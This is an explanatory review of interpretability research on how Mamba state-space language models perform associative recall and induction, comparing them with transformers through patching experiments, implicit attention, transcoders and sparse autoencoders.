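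In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) compared seven architectures on this task. Their main models had two layers and widths from 16 to 256. Each document contained 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. At width 256, the Mamba model gave the right answer an average probability of 90.3%, compared with 100% for the attention model and less than 30% for three of the other state-space or convolutional designs.

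To find out how the models did it, Arora and colleagues changed the relevant key in the list, which removed the information needed for the answer. They then restored the original vector at the input to the second layer, one token at a time. The table gives the probability of the right answer at width 256.

| Model | Original | Key changed | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the final query |
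|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

In the attention model, the first layer moved the key to the value's position, which is the first step of the two-head circuit. In Mamba, the information was already at the final query before the second layer began, so the first layer had done the whole task. Arora and colleagues initially classified this as direct retrieval rather than induction.

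Training one-layer models confirmed the difference. One-layer Mamba reached 96.25% accuracy at width 256, slightly better than the two-layer version's 91.25%, while the one-layer attention model failed to learn the task.

When the researchers trained Mamba with no convolution in its layer, or with one that covered only the current token, it failed almost completely. Performance jumped when the convolution covered two tokens. This suggested that the convolution formed the pairs, so they restored its output at different tokens to see where it placed the key.

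Ten of the trained Mamba models performed well enough to analyse. In nine, the first layer's convolution moved the key to the next key in the list. In "C 3 F", for example, "C" and "3" come together at "F", as "lamp" and "river" come together at "green". In the tenth, the second layer's convolution moved the key to its value. Arora and colleagues concluded that Mamba performs induction after all, because it forms the pair and then retrieves it.

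Their change of view shows why there is no simple answer to whether Mamba uses the "same algorithm" as a transformer. Mamba appears to solve the task in one step when viewed only at the boundary between layers, but inside the layer it uses two steps that resemble a transformer's.

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* reports a similar experiment with one-layer models and 16 pairs. Its authors removed the input-dependent forgetting, the gate and the SiLU in turn, and average accuracy stayed at 1.00. Accuracy was still 1.00 when they shortened the convolution from four tokens to two, but with a convolution of one token it fell to 0.06, about the 1/16 expected from picking one of the 16 values at random. The model apparently still stored which values had appeared, but not which key went with each.

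The paper also provides evidence for the reading step in a trained linear model, evidence that is missing for mamba-130m. The authors calculated how the model's weights combine each stored pair of tokens with the current token. The match depended almost entirely on the stored key and the query, and the output almost entirely on the stored value.

### When the key and value are apart

A fixed-length convolution can pair a key with a value only if they are close together, and in ordinary language they often aren't. To answer a question about who ate the chicken, a model has to link "John" to "chicken" whether the text reads "John had chicken" or "John decided to have chicken".

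Arora and colleagues designed a second task, associative treecall, to test this. They generated sequences from a random grammar in which each phrase has a head, called the "parent" of the other words in the phrase. The model gets one of those other words and must predict its parent, which may be several tokens away. Mamba matched or outperformed the other architectures at every width.

Part of that performance may come from memorising the grammar, since some pairs are more common than others. When the researchers withheld 20% of the possible pairs from training, every architecture did much worse on those pairs. Mamba still generalised somewhat, but its results depended more on memorisation than those of other models.

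At width 256, removing the convolution no longer prevented Mamba from learning the original version of the task. The model scored 93.4%, and the researchers could restore most of its performance by intervening at the value. It had learned two-layer induction, as attention models do. One layer's SSM combined the key and value, and the next layer retrieved the pair.

It isn't clear why Mamba could learn this method here but not in the simpler recall task. Arora and colleagues point to the variable distance between key and value, which a short convolution handles badly. But the grammar also has only 20 words, compared with 8,192 tokens in the recall task, and a small vocabulary may make the method easier to learn without a convolution. Training a model on the recall task with 20 tokens would help separate these explanations.

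### From toy models to pretrained ones

Training a small Mamba model without a convolution shows whether the architecture can learn recall by other means, while disabling the convolution in the pretrained mamba-130m would only show that the finished model depends on it.

The one-token delay also appears in the small models that Arora and colleagues trained from scratch on synthetic data, so it doesn't depend on the original Mamba models' training run or training text. They used existing code for the Mamba layer, though, so a quirk of that code could still contribute to the delay.

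Recall also doesn't require the delay of storing a key-value pair one token after the value. A one-layer model with a two-token convolution has to combine the key and value at the value's position, because the convolution can't reach the key from the next token. Such a model reached perfect accuracy in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*. It remains unexplained why models with longer convolutions usually learn to store the pair one token later.

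Small models are much less informative about which layers of a pretrained model perform recall. In Arora and colleagues' models with one to three layers, Mamba usually solved recall in the first layer. In mamba-130m, layer 17, which has 17 layers before it, performs most of the recall.

Theory derived from small models can also describe possibilities that a pretrained model doesn't use. According to *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, several layers can combine their memory, so that four layers with 3 entries per channel perform like one layer with 12. Mamba-130m doesn't seem to divide induction across layers this way, since the effect of layer 17 is about 4.5 to 13 times that of layer 20, depending on the gap.

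Pretrained models also have to handle patterns that these tasks leave out. The same paper tested pretrained Mamba-2 models of 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters on lists of random eight-letter keys with five-digit values. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer, as the theory predicts. The largest model did best, but accuracy didn't consistently increase with size among the smaller ones. A random eight-letter string normally takes up several tokens, so a single short convolution probably couldn't cover the whole key and its value. When these models succeed, they must use more than the one-layer circuit.

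*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes a mechanism that might fill this gap. In both transformers and SSM-based language models, it finds heads that summarise a segment of text, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, at a single token. Heads in later layers then retrieve the relevant summary. The patterns are smoother and less distinct in SSMs. Arora and colleagues suggest that the two-layer induction they saw in Mamba without convolutions may explain such findings.

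A pretrained Mamba may thus use layer 17's circuit for adjacent tokens and a longer process for associations across phrases. Repeating the path patching in mamba-130m with a varying number of words between A and B would test this. If layer 17's convolution stopped mattering once A was out of its reach, but the model still predicted B, an earlier layer would have to be forming the pair.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also proposed looking for Mamba's versions of the greater-than and docstring circuits, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

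## Tracing circuits to single channels and sparse features

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that mamba-370m stores the names in layer 39, but their experiments changed all 2,048 of that layer's channels together. Plotting the channels' step sizes gave them little insight. They suggested that future work break the activations into simpler features and search for a circuit among those. Nobody appears to have since published a study that locates the names in particular channels.

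A direct test seems feasible. In the example prompt, "Lucas" enters layer 39's state at "and". The state consists of 2,048 separate memories, so a researcher could overwrite some of them with values from the "Daniel" prompt and look for the smallest group whose replacement changes the answer. Patching the SSM input channel by channel would isolate individual channels less well, because changing one channel's input also affects what the others write and read.

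Endy and colleagues offer a way to narrow the search. They rank each layer's channels by the size of their A factors, which determine how much old memory a channel keeps. They call the top third context-dependent and the bottom third context-independent, and set the output of one group to zero. They used this method to study factual recall, but it would also suit IOI, because a channel that carries "Lucas" to the end of the prompt has to keep it for thirteen tokens and so is more likely to be in the top third.

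### A channel as a very small attention head

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, treated each Mamba channel as having its own implicit attention pattern. The pattern consists of the weights that link the output at token t to the SSM input at an earlier token s:

weight(t, s) = C_t × (A_t A_(t−1) … A_(s+1)) × B_s

The product of the A terms starts at s+1 because the forgetting at token s only affects older memories.

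In this example, all the numbers are invented. Two channels, P and Q, each have a memory of two numbers, and token s is two tokens before t. Both channels use the same projection W_B x_s = (2, 1) and the same C_t = (1, 0.5).

| | Channel P | Channel Q |
|---|---|---|
| Step size at s | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B_s | (1, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| A at each of the next two tokens | (0.9, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.4) |
| Share left at t | (0.81, 0.64) | (0.25, 0.16) |
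| Weight on token s | 1 × 0.81 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.97 | 1 × 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.16 × 0.1 = 0.058 |

If the SSM input at s is 2 in both channels, it contributes 1.94 to P's output at t but only 0.116 to Q's. A researcher can therefore treat P like an attention head that attends to s. The input projection determines what P carries, and the output projection determines what P adds to the residual stream.

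The comparison has limits. A transformer's attention weights are positive and add up to 1, while Mamba's weights can be negative and add up to anything, so 0.97 doesn't mean that 97% of P's attention goes to s. A head in GPT-2 small also copies 64 numbers from each token, whereas a channel copies one. A single number is unlikely to identify a name reliably, so layer 39 probably spreads each name over many channels.

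Channels are also less independent than heads. Each head in GPT-2 computes its own queries and keys, but Ali and colleagues point out that Mamba's channels differ only in A and the step size, and share the projections that produce B and C. If C at the last token picks out "Lucas" by matching a label, as in the possible reading mechanism described earlier, every channel in layer 39 uses the same query. It may therefore make more sense to look for a group of channels that keep the name long enough for the layer to read it than for a single channel that selects the right name.

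Ali and colleagues average the per-channel maps into one map per layer, which discards the detail needed to search for name channels.

Large weights can also be unrelated to the task. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) measured implicit attention in Falcon-Mamba-7B and found that the first token received the most, increasingly so in deeper layers. Transformers have a similar tendency, known as an attention sink. A researcher studying layer 39 should therefore look for weights that matter when a name changes, not just the largest ones.

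### From a feature back to a channel

In the blog post *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits*, Ruggeri (2026) used implicit attention to trace a small circuit to a single channel. His method adapts transcoders, which are wide networks with one hidden layer, trained to imitate part of a model. Only a few of the hidden units, called features, are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it becomes active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output.

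In a transformer, a transcoder usually replaces an MLP. Mamba has no separate MLP, so Ruggeri trained transcoders, called MambaCoders, that each predict a whole layer's output from that layer's input. To measure how much one feature activates another in a later layer at the same token, he multiplied the first feature's activation by the dot product of its decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector.

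To trace a feature back to an earlier token, he returns to the original Mamba layer and scores each channel:

attribution = weight(t, s) × x_s × e

Here x_s is the channel's SSM input at s, and e is the entry of the feature's encoder vector for that channel. In the earlier example, if x_s is 2 and e is 0.3, channel P scores 0.97 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.582. (The channels and the residual stream use different coordinates, so a full calculation also has to take the encoder vector back through the layer's output projection. The formula in the post doesn't show this step.)

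The post also starts the product of A terms at s instead of s+1, which multiplies the score by an extra A_s. This could be a slip in the notation, but it would matter if the code did the same. In the worked example of the recurrence, A was 0.1 at "Lauren", where the channel wrote most strongly, so the extra factor would cut that token's score to a tenth of its correct value.

#### The "hungry" circuit

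Ruggeri tested the method on a four-layer Mamba model that he trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. After "I'm so", the model predicted words like "excited", "glad" and "happy". When he put "I like to eat toasts for breakfast." before it, the top prediction became "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 activated strongly at the last token.

He then activated this feature artificially after "I'm so" alone, and the top prediction changed from "excited" to "hungry". Activating it after "Once Upon a Time" produced stories about dinners, baking and kitchens. This is good evidence that the feature can push the model's predictions towards food and hunger. He doesn't report switching it off in the breakfast prompt, so it's unclear whether the model's prediction of "hungry" there depends on it.

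The attribution formula traced feature 3498's activity at the last token to channel 920 in layer 0, which appeared to carry information from "eat". Ruggeri describes the circuit as causally verified, but his causal tests cover only the feature, and the evidence for channel 920 is its attribution score. A simple test would be to disable that channel and check whether the feature still responds, ideally with other channels disabled for comparison.

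#### How the method could miss the one-position shift

Ruggeri traces through the convolution and the gate by approximating each as a scaling factor. For each channel and token, the factor is the value after the operation divided by the value before it. He calls this a "brute approximation" and says it works when the SSM does most of the mixing between tokens.

This is harmless for the gate, which acts on each token separately, but not for the convolution. In the invented example of layer 39's convolution, the channel's value at "and" was −0.4 before the convolution and 1.86 after it. Multiplying by the scaling factor, 1.86 / −0.4 = −4.65, gives the right total but attributes all of it to "and". The token "and" contributed only −0.04, while "Lucas", one token earlier, contributed 1.8.

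On IOI, the method would therefore probably report that layer 39 reads "and", and would miss the name. A better version would trace each convolution slice separately, since the slices' contributions add up exactly before the SiLU.

The same problem makes the "hungry" circuit harder to interpret. If the small model stored words one token late, we would expect the trace to end at "toasts" instead of "eat". Channel 920 might therefore store "eat" without a delay, but the SSM input at "eat" also contains information from earlier words, which the method would attribute to "eat".

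MambaCoders are also limited for IOI because they receive only the residual vector at the current token, while a layer's output also depends on earlier tokens. If "Lucas" reaches the final "to" only through layer 39's memory, a MambaCoder for layer 39 can't reproduce the name. Ruggeri acknowledges a related problem in a model's last layer and considers it minor. A researcher would have to find a feature in layers 40 to 47 that responds to the name, then trace the name back through the original layer 39.

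### Similar features in Mamba and Pythia

Sparse autoencoders also break activations into features, but they reconstruct their input instead of predicting a layer's output. Wang and colleagues at Fudan used them to compare mamba-130m with Pythia-160M. They trained one autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each layer, for a total of 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba.

They ran both models on a million tokens of web text and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely. A correlation of 1 means that the two features rise and fall together perfectly. They repeated the comparison with a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and with new autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

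| What the Pythia features were compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| mamba-130m | 0.74 |
| Pythia with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| the same Pythia, with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |

Even two sets of autoencoders trained on the same model don't match perfectly, so 0.81 is a more sensible ceiling than 1. The average for Mamba is only 0.02 lower than for the second Pythia. The comparison may slightly favour Mamba, because each feature had candidates from 24 layers instead of 12. Over 30% of the Pythia features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 4 most likely matched one around Mamba's layer 8.

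Most of the closest matches were simple features that respond to one token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. These matches aren't surprising, because the two models share a tokenizer and training text. Complex features are better evidence of whether the models process language in similar ways, and they matched less closely, usually with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues point out that complex features in the two Pythia models also matched less well, so Mamba's architecture isn't the only reason for the weaker matches.

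In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj (2026) compared mamba-130m with the smaller Pythia-70m over 10 million tokens and classified only 0.02% of features as divergent. Pythia had separate features for some unusual kinds of formatting, while Mamba combined unrelated kinds in a single feature. Nagaraj suggests that Mamba combines them because this saves space in its fixed-size memory. This is plausible, but the evidence is a qualitative look at very few features in two models that differ in size as well as architecture.

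These results do not show that the two architectures use similar circuits, because the comparison matches features only by when they are active, not by how each model computes or uses them. Suppose both models have a feature that is active whenever a name appears for the second time. The transformer might compute it with a head that attends to the first mention and use it to redirect attention, while Mamba might compute it by comparing the name with its memory and use it to subtract the name. The two features would still correlate almost perfectly.

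Autoencoders on the residual stream also can't detect steps inside a layer. In mamba-130m's induction circuit, the pair of tokens is in layer 17's SSM input and state, but these autoencoders only receive the residual stream after the layer. In a transformer's induction circuit, the residual stream contains the pair between the circuit's two layers.

A feature circuit of the kind that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso proposed for IOI would show more, because researchers would have to patch the features and measure the effects. However, searches for circuits made of larger components can return different sets of connections for the same behaviour, and Makou and colleagues say it is still unknown whether feature circuits have the same problem.

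### Amplifying part of a layer

Mohan and colleagues, who identified layer 20 as the general bottleneck in mamba-130m, also tried to improve the model by amplifying parts of that layer. They call these parts activation subspace bottlenecks, and their method has three stages:

1. Find the layer. They decomposed each layer's weights into sparsely used parts and measured the entropy of how much each part contributes. Layer 20 had the highest entropy, 1.19, compared with 1.04 in layers 0 to 18.
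2. Find the subspaces. Within layer 20, they selected 668 of 768 subspaces whose activity varied most with the step size. They then set each one to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.
3. Scale the activations. They multiplied 435 subspaces by 5, because removing any of these lowered accuracy by at least 2%. They multiplied another 155, whose removal made little difference, by 2.

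High entropy usually means that contributions are spread evenly, so the peak alone is odd evidence for a bottleneck. Removing the layer gives more convincing evidence, because it changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 813, compared with 1.0 for the layers on either side.

The researchers report that scaling improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. They chose the settings using general text and didn't retune them for each benchmark.

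Some of the detailed results are hard to reconcile with this. For mamba-130m, the paper reports an average improvement of 23.32% but a largest improvement of 17.5%, on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval. Both figures can't be right if they use the same scale. In a separate IFEval test, scaling layer 20 left accuracy unchanged at 72.5%, while scaling nearby layers lowered it to between 59% and 69%. The choice of layer therefore mattered, but this test shows no gain from the method.

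The study also doesn't isolate a small circuit. The researchers amplified 590 of 768 subspaces, or 77%. These subspaces don't seem to correspond to channels, since layer 20 has 1,536 channels. Their method adjusts most of a layer at once, and it doesn't show which part would carry a name.

### When a signature doesn't identify the circuit

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* gives reasons not to assume that any channels found to respond strongly to names in layer 39 are the circuit. It studies the state sink, the tendency of Mamba models to have unusually large step sizes at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the start-of-text marker.

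The study compares each unit's average response to each type of boundary token with its average response to ordinary tokens. A unit is a "specialist" if the difference exceeds a threshold for only one type, and "dual" if it exceeds it for two. In mamba-370m, 20.2% of channels are specialists for the opening marker and 21.8% are dual. Many channels in the IOI model may therefore have strong responses unrelated to names.

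In the original Mamba, this classification was a useful guide to what channels do. Silencing the opening-marker specialists in mamba-130m raised the loss on the first eight tokens after the marker by 3.76 nats more than silencing the same number of random channels.

It was less reliable for the heads of Mamba-2. Dual heads respond similarly to opening markers and line breaks, so we might expect them to matter for both. The table shows how much silencing each group of heads in a 2.7-billion-parameter model increased the loss, in nats, beyond the effect of silencing random heads.

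| Predictions tested | Text | Opening-marker specialists | Dual heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| just after the opening marker | WikiText-2 | 1.84 | 1.14 |
| just after the opening marker | the Pile | 2.26 | 1.00 |
| line breaks | WikiText-2 | 7.42 | −5.79 |
| line breaks | the Pile | 1.57 | 0.53 |

On WikiText-2, the opening-marker specialists were very important for predicting line breaks, while silencing dual heads did less harm than silencing random heads. This contrast is much smaller on the Pile. The dual heads' responses had a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.90, not far above the 0.82 to 0.86 reached by random groups of heads from the same layers.

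A second group of heads, nearly separate from the specialists, had at least as large an effect. The two groups shared only 13 of 254 heads. To check whether those 13 explained the result, the researchers removed them from both groups and tested the remaining heads. In both models and on both kinds of prediction, at least one of the reduced groups still had a clear effect, so the shared heads couldn't explain the whole result.

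The original Mamba partly shares this problem. In one test, the models had to retrieve a piece of information from a 1,024-token text. Silencing the specialists reduced successful retrievals from 30 out of 30 to none in both Mamba-2.8b and the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2. Silencing other units with strong step-size activity left retrieval intact in Mamba-2 but also reduced successes to none in Mamba-2.8b, so at least two groups of channels were essential in that model.

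The study recommends selecting units in two ways, then silencing those that only one method selects. For layer 39, one method could select the channels with the largest implicit attention to the stored name, and the other could select the channels whose states change the answer most when patched. If silencing the channels found only by patching changed the answer, selecting by attention alone would have missed part of the circuit.
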